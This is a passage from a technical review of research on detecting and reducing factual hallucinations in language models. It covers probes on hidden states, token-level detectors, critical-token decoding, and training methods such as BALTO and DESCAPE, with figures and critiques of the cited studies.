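The misconception about *T. rex* points to a more basic objection. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. Usually the two go together, because a model that has nothing to recall has to guess. But a model can also recall the wrong thing. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in its training data, so it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". (The paper contrasts this with the supposedly true statement that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually taught there, so the example is itself an error of this kind.)

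To test the idea, the researchers asked two models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. For each answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the person. They called the other errors unassociated.

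They then trained and tested detectors on each kind of error separately, always mixed with an equal number of correct answers. The AUROC scores for Llama 3 8B were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

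All four signals detected guesses easily but had trouble with associated errors. Similarly, after being trained to decline such questions, the model refused 82 per cent of new questions that would have led to unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that would have led to associated ones.

Associated errors were a minority, 1,406 out of 8,787, but they were concentrated among well-known people, whom users presumably ask about most. They made up about 1 per cent of all errors for the least-known group and nearly 30 per cent for the best-known group.

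The objection is strong but not conclusive. Cheang and colleagues' definition of associated errors guarantees some resemblance to correct answers, since both depend heavily on the person's name. An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond recall. Their probe seems to read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written the answer. A probe on the answer itself might do better, because "born" and "Chicago" are both in the text by then.

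One of Orgad and colleagues' experiments supports this last possibility. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe on the exact answer tokens to select the best one. For some kinds of question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The improvement was large even where the model usually repeated one wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one, so the hidden states in those cases must have distinguished the right answer from the common wrong one. The probe could not help when none of the 30 answers was right.

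### Errors that would escape

If Cheang and colleagues are even partly right, the errors most likely to escape a probe are those where the wrong word has a real connection to the subject. Examples include:

- a city where someone worked, given as their birthplace
- a date of death in place of a date of birth
- Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize year, 1903, in place of her second
- Paul McCartney as the husband of Jane Asher, to whom he was once engaged

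Errors like these may be common. In Shen and colleagues' test, most of GPT-4o's wrong answers confused entities or substituted dates. These categories aren't the same as Cheang and colleagues', and a confused name could still be a guess, but the two sets probably overlap considerably.

Selecting better tokens wouldn't solve this problem, because the hidden state at a wrong detail can look just like the one at a correct detail. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources instead. Critical tokens could help with that, since a fact-checker could look up the details a classifier marks, such as "1903", even if the classifier doesn't judge whether they are correct.

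## Flagging false names and numbers as they are written

LAFaCT and HaMI check a reply only after the model has finished it. A detector that scores each name, date and figure as it appears could warn the reader or stop the model mid-sentence.

### Why entities suit live detection

Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1903, for discovering radium and polonium". The false year is complete several words before the sentence ends, so a detector could flag it there. Most fact-checking systems can't do this because they wait for the finished text. They then split it into atomic facts and rewrite each as a separate sentence, which loses the link to the original tokens. One sentence can produce tens of claims, and checking each claim takes several web searches and language model calls.

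Obeso and colleagues therefore trained their probes on entities such as names, dates and citations. An entity starts and ends at a clear token, so they could copy its label to every token in it. They expected this to catch most factual errors, because a false claim usually contains an invented or misused entity.

That may be optimistic, since only about two-fifths of the false words in Yeh and colleagues' biographies belonged to named entities. But in practice, Obeso and colleagues' labels cover more than names and numbers. The median labelled span is 5 tokens long, and a tenth are 13 tokens or longer. A random sample includes "four children together" and a whole clause about a treaty that the U.S. Senate supposedly never ratified. The longer spans often contain relational errors, in which the names are real but the connection between them is false.

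### Labels from web search

The researchers needed long answers with many checkable details. They started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, which they call LongFact++. The new prompts cover:

- 1,000 narrow topics in fields such as medicine, law and history, with 20 questions on each
- 500 biographies
- about 1,000 requests for text with references
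- 500 questions about landmark court cases

They chose famous cases because models often refused to answer questions about obscure ones, and a refusal contains few entities to label. In each prompt, they also asked for as many specific names, numbers, dates and places as possible, so the answers probably contain more errors than ordinary ones.

Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Its instructions required each entity to be real and correct in its sentence. The last two labels both counted as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could be counted as one because Claude couldn't confirm it.

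To test the labels, a person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71 to 92 per cent. For a larger test, the researchers had a model rephrase 100 Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. Claude flagged 729 of the errors, or 80.6 per cent, but it also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities.

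Whenever Claude extracted a span containing an inserted error, it labelled the span correctly. All 175 misses were errors that it never picked out for checking, or that were lost because its copy of the text didn't match the original. The weak point was deciding what to check, which is what a critical-token classifier is designed to do.

The false alarms are more worrying. Suppose 15 per cent of the entities in a model's answers are false, and Claude flags all of these and 15.8 per cent of the true ones. Out of 100 entities, it would label 15 false ones and about 13 true ones as hallucinated, so nearly half of those labels would be wrong. It would disagree with a perfect annotator on 13 per cent of entities, which is close to the 16 per cent disagreement in the human check.

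The test labels came from the same process, so a probe can score well partly by predicting which details Claude will fail to confirm. Relabelling 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the probes' AUROC by about 0.01. This suggests the results don't depend much on which of the two models labels the answers, but both could make the same mistakes.

### How well the probes worked

The main test used two versions of the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, one linear and one with LoRA adapters. An entity's score was the highest score among its tokens.

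The researchers compared the probes with semantic entropy, a method that needs more computation. It samples ten continuations from the point just before the entity, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups. The first three columns of numbers are AUROC scores, and the last is the share of false entities that the adapter version found at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

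| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | With adapters | Recall with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Semantic entropy may do badly on long answers because it also counts uncertainty about which fact to state next. Claim-conditioned probability excludes that uncertainty, but Obeso and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

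Asking the model itself also worked poorly on long answers. When the researchers asked Llama whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination, AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia. Training the model for this task barely helped.

The probes' AUROC was similar for dates, people, organisations and other common entity types. Dates may be wrong more often than places, but false dates don't seem much harder to detect.

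### From recall to false alarms

Recall of 72 per cent sounds useful, but precision also depends on the base rate. These are the expected results for 1,000 entities, with the false-positive rate still at 10 per cent:

| Entities that are false | Errors flagged | True entities flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 108 | 85 | 56% |
| 5% | 36 | 95 | 28% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

A more accurate model therefore makes the same detector less useful. If only one entity in a hundred is wrong, a reader would have to check about 15 flagged entities to find one error. A stricter threshold would flag fewer correct entities, but the detector would also miss more errors.

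These figures also leave out any false alarms outside the labelled entities. In the test, Claude had marked where each entity began and ended, and the researchers scored only those spans. In real use, nobody marks the entities, and the probe scores every token, including "the" and "which".

Liang and Wang trained probes on the same kind of data and scored individual tokens. Their linear probe had a precision of 88 per cent on LongFact but only 12 per cent on TriviaQA, where it found 33 per cent of the false tokens. A small neural network raised precision on TriviaQA to 39 per cent. On an expanded version of LongFact, however, the same network found only 8 per cent of the false tokens. It could find 64 per cent at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, so its threshold was probably much too high for that dataset. (The paper's accuracy and AUROC figures are identical to four decimal places in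 all eight comparisons, so at least one of the two is probably misreported.)

### Stopping before a wrong answer

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to decide when a model should decline to answer. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. If any token scored above 0.5, the program stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

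Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1 per cent of the questions without the probe and 19.1 per cent with it. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 27.9 to 50.4 per cent. Multiplying these figures together gives the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions:

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
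| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe removed 83 per cent of the wrong answers and 55 per cent of the right ones. The model lost 11.6 right answers to avoid 45.4 wrong ones, so this is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The probe would lower the model's score on a benchmark that doesn't penalise errors. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too high for practical use.

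The rule would work even worse on long answers, because a single false alarm is enough to stop the model. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, an answer with 20 true entities would have two false alarms on average. If these occurred independently, 88 per cent of such answers would contain at least one. For long answers, it makes more sense to flag the doubtful entity for a check than to discard the answer.

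### Other models, other lengths, mathematics

A detector would be easier to maintain if it didn't need new labels for every model. Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe on each of five models and tested it on the answers of the other four. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models scored higher. Answers from larger models were also harder to judge, perhaps because they included correct facts that the smaller model hadn't learned.

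These results make it less likely that the probe relies on something found only in the model that wrote the answer, such as a trace of having guessed. The probe may instead be detecting details that are implausible to the model reading the text. An open model could therefore read the answers of a closed model whose hidden states aren't available, but this means running a second model over the whole answer.

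Training data also transferred between models. A probe on Mistral Small did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with a difference of at most 0.02.

Probes transferred better from long answers to trivia questions than in the other direction. On trivia questions, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. Trivia-trained probes were about 0.10 behind on long answers, and more trivia data didn't close the gap. This is inconvenient because trivia answers are much easier to label. A trivia reply has one answer to judge, while a long text mixes true and false details that the probe has to tell apart.

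The most surprising result was on MATH, a set of competition problems absent from the probes' training data. The solutions had no entities to score, so the researchers used the highest token score in each one. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88, which suggests that they detect something broader than invented names and dates, perhaps the model's general uncertainty.

The length of the solutions could be a simpler explanation for some of the result, though. The highest of 500 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100, even if none of the tokens is wrong, and hard problems usually need longer solutions and produce more mistakes. Comparing right and wrong solutions of the same length would show how much of the result is due to length.

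### The first token of a false span

If a detector is meant to interrupt a model, it matters which token reveals the error. Snel and Oh examined answers from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B in the RAGTruth dataset, where people had marked content that the source documents didn't support. They reran the models to recover the token probabilities and measured how well each token's entropy separated false tokens from the rest.

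In all four models, AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false span but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. This makes sense if the model is uncertain when it chooses a false detail but not when it finishes writing it. But the strength of the signal at the first token varied widely between answers, so a fixed threshold would be unreliable.

The comparison may also overstate how useful the first token is for detecting false spans. Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of false spans with true tokens in general, most of which are ordinary words or continue something already begun. The first token of a true name can be uncertain too, as in the list of films that could have started with any of three titles. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of false names with those of true names. This would require labels for both, which critical-token labeling would supply.

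Entropy is high where the model makes its choice, but a hidden state can represent the whole name only once the name is complete. This may be why Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the last token of the exact answer, and why Obeso and colleagues expected their probe to concentrate on the final digits of a false year.

The type of detail also matters. When a model writes the birth year of someone born in the twentieth century, there is little uncertainty about "19" and more about the digits that follow. A live detector should probably give an early warning at the first token and a firmer assessment when the name or number is complete.

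### Detectors for any kind of error

Three detectors from 2026 are not limited to entities. All three read finished answers in their published tests.

| Detector | What counts as false | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| TokenHD | any mistake in a solution | the question and answer |
| CORTEX | content the retrieved documents don't support | an open model's hidden states |
| Itkin's network | content the source document doesn't support | 33 features computed from the text |

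*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, published in May, presents a detector called TokenHD. Its labels cover wrong calculations, invalid inferences, unsupported claims and false intermediate conclusions. TokenHD was trained on about 49,000 solutions to mathematics problems written by GPT-4o-mini, and most of the solutions were incorrect. Four other models marked the errors, and the researchers averaged their marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed most with GPT-5 and o3. On one test, this weighting raised the F1 of the combined labels from 60 to 78.

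The largest TokenHD model, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 64 to 69 on incorrect solutions from four sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 scored 47 to 56 and o4-mini 68 to 76, but both could write out an analysis first. TokenHD's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.90 and its AUPRC between 0.74 and 0.80. These scores leave out correct solutions, where any flagged token is a mistake, so TokenHD's precision would be lower on a normal mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

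Although it was trained only on mathematics, it scored about as well on science and finance questions, with an F1 of 64 to 66. It did worse on two sets of programming problems (49 and 41) and on mathematics solutions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash (41). More varied training data raised the programming scores to 74 and 70 but left the score on Gemini's mathematics almost unchanged. The Gemini result looks like weaker transfer between models than Obeso and colleagues found, but the two results are hard to compare because F1 depends on a fixed threshold and AUROC doesn't.

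The researchers also used the scores to choose the best of ten solutions to problems that GPT-4o-mini had first got wrong. Majority voting picked a correct solution 25.8 per cent of the time, and TokenHD 35.2 per cent. The best rule used only the score of the least suspicious token in each solution. One harmless token can't reveal a mistake elsewhere, so the scores may partly reflect the quality of the whole solution, or just its length.

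GPT-4o-mini corrected only slightly more of its wrong solutions when it was shown where the mistakes were. Within three attempts, it corrected 16.9 per cent when told only that the solutions were wrong, 19.9 per cent when TokenHD marked the suspicious parts, and 20.3 per cent when shown the labelled errors. Better detection could hardly have raised the rate further, because the model often couldn't fix an error even after being shown it.

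### Checking an answer against its documents

CORTEX, which Furumai and colleagues published in June, is for answers based on retrieved documents. An open model reads the same answer twice, once with the documents and once without them. For each token, the method computes

Δh = h(with documents) − h(without documents)

where h is the hidden state in the final layer. If a document says that Curie won her second prize in 1911, adding it should change the model's representation of "1911" in the answer. An unsupported "1903" should change less, or in a different way.

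A supported token can also show little direct change if an earlier part of the answer has already stated the fact. CORTEX therefore computes a second quantity, c, which is the current token's Δh minus the attention-weighted average Δh of the earlier answer tokens. A small neural network scores each token from Δh and c, and the smoothing step then combines the scores of neighbouring tokens.

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, using three open models as readers. Average precision, a common way of computing AUPRC, was between 0.55 and 0.59, compared with about 0.05 for guessing and 0.42 to 0.46 for the best competing method. AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94. With Qwen3 8B as the reader, each part of the method helped:

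| Version | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Δh only | 0.47 | 0.907 |
| Δh and c | 0.53 | 0.916 |
| Δh, c and smoothing | 0.59 | 0.937 |

The comparison somewhat favours CORTEX, because most of the competing methods were built to judge whole answers and the researchers had to adapt them to single tokens. On whole answers, CORTEX was only about as good as the best of them. CORTEX also treats a true statement as an error if the documents don't support it. That may suit a customer-service system that should use only approved documents, but not a general assistant.

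Itkin's method, from a preprint dated June 2026, works without access to the model that wrote the answer or to any other model's hidden states. Twenty of its 33 features describe the text itself, such as whether a word contains digits or appears in the source document. Seven come from a model that checks whether the source supports each sentence, and six come from the probabilities of a small language model. No single feature had an AUROC above 0.641, but the two-way network that combined them reached 0.840 on RAGTruth.

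Much of that came from the order of the words:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 0.730 |
| Neural network, one token at a time | 0.765 |
| Two-way network, words shuffled | 0.791 |
| Two-way network, words in order | 0.840 |

The network can use clear evidence at one word to judge the uncertain words around it, which should help with the later tokens of a false span. Limiting it to reading forwards, as live detection requires, lowered AUROC to 0.802 and average precision from 0.282 to 0.217. On answers from a model left out of training, the version that reads in both directions had an average AUROC of 0.808, and its lowest score was 0.781, on GPT-4's answers.

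An average precision of 0.282 is about five times the chance level of 0.056, but still low. The network was also poor at finding where errors begin and end, with an F1 of 0.394 for whole spans, compared with 0.589 for a fine-tuned encoder. CORTEX's scores are much higher, but they come from only one of the three RAGTruth tasks, so the two methods weren't tested on the same data. Pooling tasks with very different error rates may also have inflated Itkin's AUROC, the problem that Dubanowska and colleagues found in other detectors.

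### Where a critical-token classifier could help

All these detectors predict whether a token is wrong. A separate classifier that predicts whether a token matters could help choose what to check, reduce false alarms and require fewer web searches.

Choosing what to check has had the most direct test. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used two probes on the model Gemma 3 12B:

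1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the spans in each training answer that state something checkable, whether true or false.
2. The first probe learns to find these spans. At each token, it predicts whether the token belongs to the same span as the one before.
3. Gemini checks each span with web search and labels it as supported or hallucinated.
4. The second probe reads the hidden states across a whole span and learns to predict this label.

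The first probe is close to a critical-token classifier, since its labels don't depend on whether a claim is true. Prasad and colleagues found that reliable error detection depended on the two-step design. Their main result, 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model, is for a larger system that also trains the model and corrects its answers, so it doesn't show how much the first probe contributed. Reading the whole span should help with names whose last token is the most informative, but it delays the verdict until the span is complete.

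The evidence for reducing false alarms is less direct. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a detector that uses grammar to divide each sentence into predicates and their arguments, roughly who did what to whom. It does not check words outside these spans, such as conjunctions. Focus, the method that scored best on HalluEntity, checks only nouns and named entities. Both use fixed grammatical rules, so neither shows whether a trained critical-token classifier would do better.

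A rough calculation shows what such a classifier could add. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which 22 are critical, and three of the critical tokens are wrong. A detector flags 70 per cent of wrong tokens and 10 per cent of correct ones. A second classifier then removes the flag from any token it labels non-critical.

| Filter | Wrong tokens flagged | Correct tokens flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
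| None | 2.1 | 19.7 | 10% |
| 80% recall, 10% false positives | 1.7 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Perfect | 2.1 | 1.9 | 53% |

This assumes that the detector flags "the" as often as a correct date and that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. A well-trained detector probably already gives most function words low scores, so the real gain would be smaller. The imperfect filter also removes a fifth of the errors the detector had found. It would be worth using only if it gave higher precision than a stricter threshold on the detector alone, at the same recall.

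The last use is to limit web searches to a few tokens. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 15 of them false. Searching for every entity that the adapter probe on Llama 3.3 70B flags would take about 19 searches instead of 100 and check about 11 of the 15 errors. Finding the 100 entities would require a critical-token classifier, since live text doesn't come with Claude's labels. Neither Obeso and colleagues nor Prasad and colleagues tested this, because both used web search to label data, not to check selected tokens in new answers. Checking the critical tokens that the probe doesn't flag would take more searches, but it is the only way to catch false details that look true in the hidden states.

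## Using critical tokens to make answers more accurate

A detector can warn the reader about a false detail or stop the model, but it can't supply the correct detail. Jin and colleagues' decoding method tries to supply it by having a second model write the critical tokens. BALTO instead trains a model using scores for the tokens that state facts, and *Look Before You Leap* steers generation with a signal from inside the model.

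### Two models write one answer

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Jin and colleagues found that the resulting chat models in the Llama 2 family recalled fewer facts than the pretrained models they came from. They therefore let the chat model write most of the answer and use the pretrained model for the critical tokens:

1. The chat model samples a token as a draft.
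2. The classifier reads the question and the answer so far, including the draft, and judges whether the draft is critical.
3. If it isn't, the program keeps it.
4. If it is, the program discards it, and the pretrained model supplies its own most probable token for that position.
5. The program adds the chosen token to the input of all three models, and repeats these steps until one of the two writing models ends the answer.

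The pretrained model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so its input starts with five example questions and answers.

The earlier question about the artist who married Jane Asher in 1981 shows how this works. On its own, the largest Llama 2 chat model wrongly named Paul McCartney, but the combined system correctly named Gerald Scarfe. The paper gives only the finished answers, so the steps below are a reconstruction that treats each word as one token.

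| Answer so far | Chat model's draft | Critical? | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| … two sons with | Jane | yes | Jane |
| … married in 1981, | is | no | is |
| … 1981, is | Paul | yes | Gerald |
| … is Gerald | a surname | yes | Scarfe |

The pretrained model can copy "Jane" from the question, so the replacement changes nothing there. The third step matters most because once "Gerald" is in the text, the chat model has to continue from it, and "McCartney" no longer fits. Without the replacement, one sampled answer went on to name three children that McCartney and Asher supposedly had.

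### What the classifier added

Jin and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. These are the 2024 results for Llama 2 70B:

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, sampling | 82.54 | 46.37 |
| Chat model, greedy | 83.29 | 46.73 |
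| Pretrained model replaces high-entropy tokens | 85.52 | 48.64 |
| Average of both models at critical tokens | 86.68 | 49.47 |
| Pretrained model replaces critical tokens | 88.02 | 51.93 |
| Pretrained model alone, greedy | 91.37 | 52.68 |

The third row is the best test of the classifier. It uses the same two models and also replaces about a tenth of the tokens, but chooses them by entropy. This simpler method produced roughly half the improvement over sampling. The classifier added another 2.5 points on TriviaQA and 3.3 on Natural Questions. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but they estimate standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.6 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They did not try a tagger instead of the classifier here either.

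The classifier's advantage was less consistent for the smallest Llama 2 model. On Natural Questions, the model scored 36.54 with the classifier and 37.23 with entropy, and three earlier decoding methods also did slightly better than the classifier.

A large pretrained model can also supply the facts in a small chat model's answers. The 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 84.89 on TriviaQA when the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model wrote its critical tokens, which is higher than the 70-billion-parameter chat model's own score.

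The results for biographies are weaker. With the smallest Llama 2 model, 63.9 per cent of the facts generated using the method matched Wikipedia, compared with 58.0 per cent for sampling and 63.8 per cent for plain greedy decoding. Part of the gain over sampling may come from answering fewer requests, since the share of replies that contained any biographical information fell from 42.2 to 38.2 per cent.

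The method's advantage over greedy decoding here is variety. The researchers sampled 100 biographies of 15 people and measured how many three- and four-word sequences the biographies shared. The overlap was almost the same as with ordinary sampling.

### Three models and a fixed sentence

The largest version of the system needs two 70-billion-parameter models and a 13-billion-parameter classifier in memory. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 306 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the chat model alone. In the smallest version, the classifier is nearly twice the size of the model it checks. The pretrained model generates only a tenth of the tokens, but it must also process everything the chat model has generated.

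The models also need similar tokenizers. If one model writes "1911" as a single token and the other writes it digit by digit, they can't easily take turns inside the number. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a method that also alternates between a pretrained model and its chat version, but avoids this problem by switching only between words. The method uses the pretrained model to make the text more varied, whereas Jin and colleagues use it for the tokens that should vary least.

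A more basic limitation is that the replacement has to fit a sentence the chat model has already begun. Suppose someone asks when Pierre Curie, who won only one Nobel Prize, won his second. If the chat model starts with "Pierre Curie won his second Nobel Prize in", the sentence will be false whatever year the pretrained model chooses.

### Does chat training still damage recall?

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method would no longer be useful, at least without a redesign, if newer training left chat models able to recall facts as well as pretrained models do. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that whether a chat model can do this depends on how its developers train it.

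The damage can still be large. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and sampled each answer several times. With the pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B, the most common answer was right for 88 per cent of the places, but with the chat version it was right for only 59 per cent. The chat version did no better when it had to complete the same unfinished sentence as the pretrained one, so the format of the question doesn't explain the gap. For Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo, the gap was only eight points, which could be chance with 100 questions.

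In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trace some of this damage to new facts in the training data. When they trained small models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts, accuracy on other facts the models had already learned fell by about 15 points. Training only on familiar facts caused no such drop. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points, even with the unfamiliar facts included.

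They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions. Its accuracy on a set of facts fell from 82.0 to 79.5 per cent with standard training, but rose to 85.2 per cent with the penalty. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) instead rewrites the training answers to match what the pretrained model can recall. This also reduced hallucinations, but the model stated fewer facts and refused more questions it could have answered.

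Other kinds of training can improve recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They rewarded the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for correct short answers and tested it on facts that were not in the training questions. Accuracy rose from 63.5 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA and from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent on Natural Questions. It did not improve on the much harder SimpleQA, where the model rarely found a correct answer to learn from. Before this training, the model could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts, so it had mostly learned to retrieve facts it already stored. Jin and colleagues use a second model for much the same purpose.

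Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, even report a case where the pretrained model did worst. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 22 per cent, the chat version 38 per cent and a version trained for reasoning 48 per cent. Guessing among the four options would be expected to score 25 per cent, so the pretrained model may have failed to follow the format. This is more likely given that its score rose to 40 per cent when the prompt told it to work through the hierarchy of codes.

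Comparing the two versions of a model is therefore a sensible first step before using Jin and colleagues' method. Khalil and Mourad's comparison took about an hour on one GPU for each version. The comparison could still underestimate the pretrained model. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained version of Mistral 7B scored 35.3 on Natural Questions and the chat version 43.1 with greedy decoding, but the two together scored 47.3. The chat model's opening words probably helped the pretrained model give the right kind of answer.

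### BALTO: training on the tokens that state facts

Reinforcement learning usually gives each answer a single score and applies it to every token. This works poorly for factual errors, because a low score would discourage the answer's correct tokens as well as its false ones. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3 8B answered financial questions, an average of only 2.8 per cent of the tokens in an answer were false.

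BALTO, which they published in June 2026, scores the tokens separately. The model writes eight answers to each question, using reference documents. A second model checks the claims against the documents and marks only the wrong part of each false one. Each token then gets a score:

- −1 if it is one of the wrong tokens
- N⁻/N⁺ if it belongs to a supported claim, where N⁻ is the number of wrong tokens in the answer and N⁺ the number of tokens in supported claims
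- 0 otherwise

If an answer has two wrong tokens and 20 tokens in supported claims, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported one gets 0.1, so the scores add up to zero. The scores balance because penalties alone could teach the model to say less, and a fixed reward for every supported token could teach it to pad its answers with safe facts. For the same reason, every token in an answer without errors gets zero.

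The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3. "Error-free" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims, and "as detailed" is the percentage that contain at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. The combined score is the product of the two.

| Model and test | Error-free before | Error-free after | As detailed after | Combined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 93.8 |
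| 8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 | 98.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| 8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| 4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| 4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 | 94.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| 4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 | 88.7 | 42.1 | 37.3 |

BALTO had the highest combined score of the training methods compared, but it lowered the smaller model's combined score on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. Many of the trained model's answers had fewer errors but also fewer facts. The combined score before training is the same as the "error-free before" column, because detail is measured against the untrained model's own answers.

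The same model, Qwen3.5 35B, supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so BALTO may have partly learned what this judge accepts. When people checked a sample of 90 answers, about 19 per cent of the claims the model had marked as false were supported. In an experiment on FinLLM-Eval, deliberately adding such false alarms, by marking 20 per cent of the supported tokens as wrong, lowered the 8B model's combined score from 53.6 to 33.2. Missing 20 per cent of the wrong tokens lowered it only to 48.7.

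Penalising only the wrong tokens also matters, because penalising every token in a false claim reduced the score to 38.6. Asking the judge to locate the wrong tokens added only about 1 per cent to the training time.

BALTO teaches a model to agree with its documents, which may be wrong. ConFiQA tests this agreement using documents deliberately made to contradict well-known facts. A model that does well on it would repeat a document's false claim that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1903.

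### Steering with an internal signal

*Look Before You Leap*, published in September 2026, uses neither critical-token labels nor reference documents. Its method, DESCAPE, relies on the experiment that showed how much names and numbers depend on a model's feed-forward blocks. For each possible next token v, the signal is

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_off(v)

where p_off is the probability when seven layers of these blocks are switched off. Besides being higher for names and numbers than for function words, δ was unusually high more often at false tokens than at true ones. The researchers therefore treat a moderate δ as a good sign and a very high one as a warning.

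Calculating δ directly requires running the model twice for every token. A small trained probe avoids this by estimating δ from the hidden state and the candidate token. Its training data came from running the model with and without the blocks on up to 3,000 ordinary instructions, so nobody had to label any facts.

DESCAPE uses the estimate in beam search, which develops several partial answers at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Each candidate token gets the score

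log p − 0.5 · max(0, δ − 3) + (0.3 if 0.5 ≤ δ < 3)

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country in Northern Europe has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. The ordinary model answered Finland, and DESCAPE correctly answered Estonia. With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this:

| Candidate | Probability | δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 50% | 5 | −0.69 − 1.00 = −1.69 |
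| Estonia | 30% | 2 | −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90 |

DESCAPE raised the factual accuracy of biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B from 47.1 to 67.2 per cent. It raised accuracy by less than one point for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and ordinary beam search did slightly better for both models.

Even for Llama, the signal may not explain most of the 20-point gain. In a smaller test with 100 prompts, the researchers' program scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus turned off and 61.6 with them on, a difference of only 3.8 points.

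On TruthfulQA, a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness rose by about 2 to 4 points for all three models. Llama's answers became more informative but slightly less truthful (62.0 per cent, down from 62.9).

Llama's answers to Natural Questions also grew from 12 to 44 tokens on average, and the share that exactly matched the reference fell from 10.1 to 1.8 per cent. The share that contained the reference anywhere in the answer, a more lenient measure, seems to have risen from 41.9 to 49.6 per cent. (The paper prints these figures under TriviaQA, but the headings must be swapped, because one method's exact-match score there is higher than its lenient score.) Longer answers have more chances to include the right words, so the rise isn't clear evidence of better recall.

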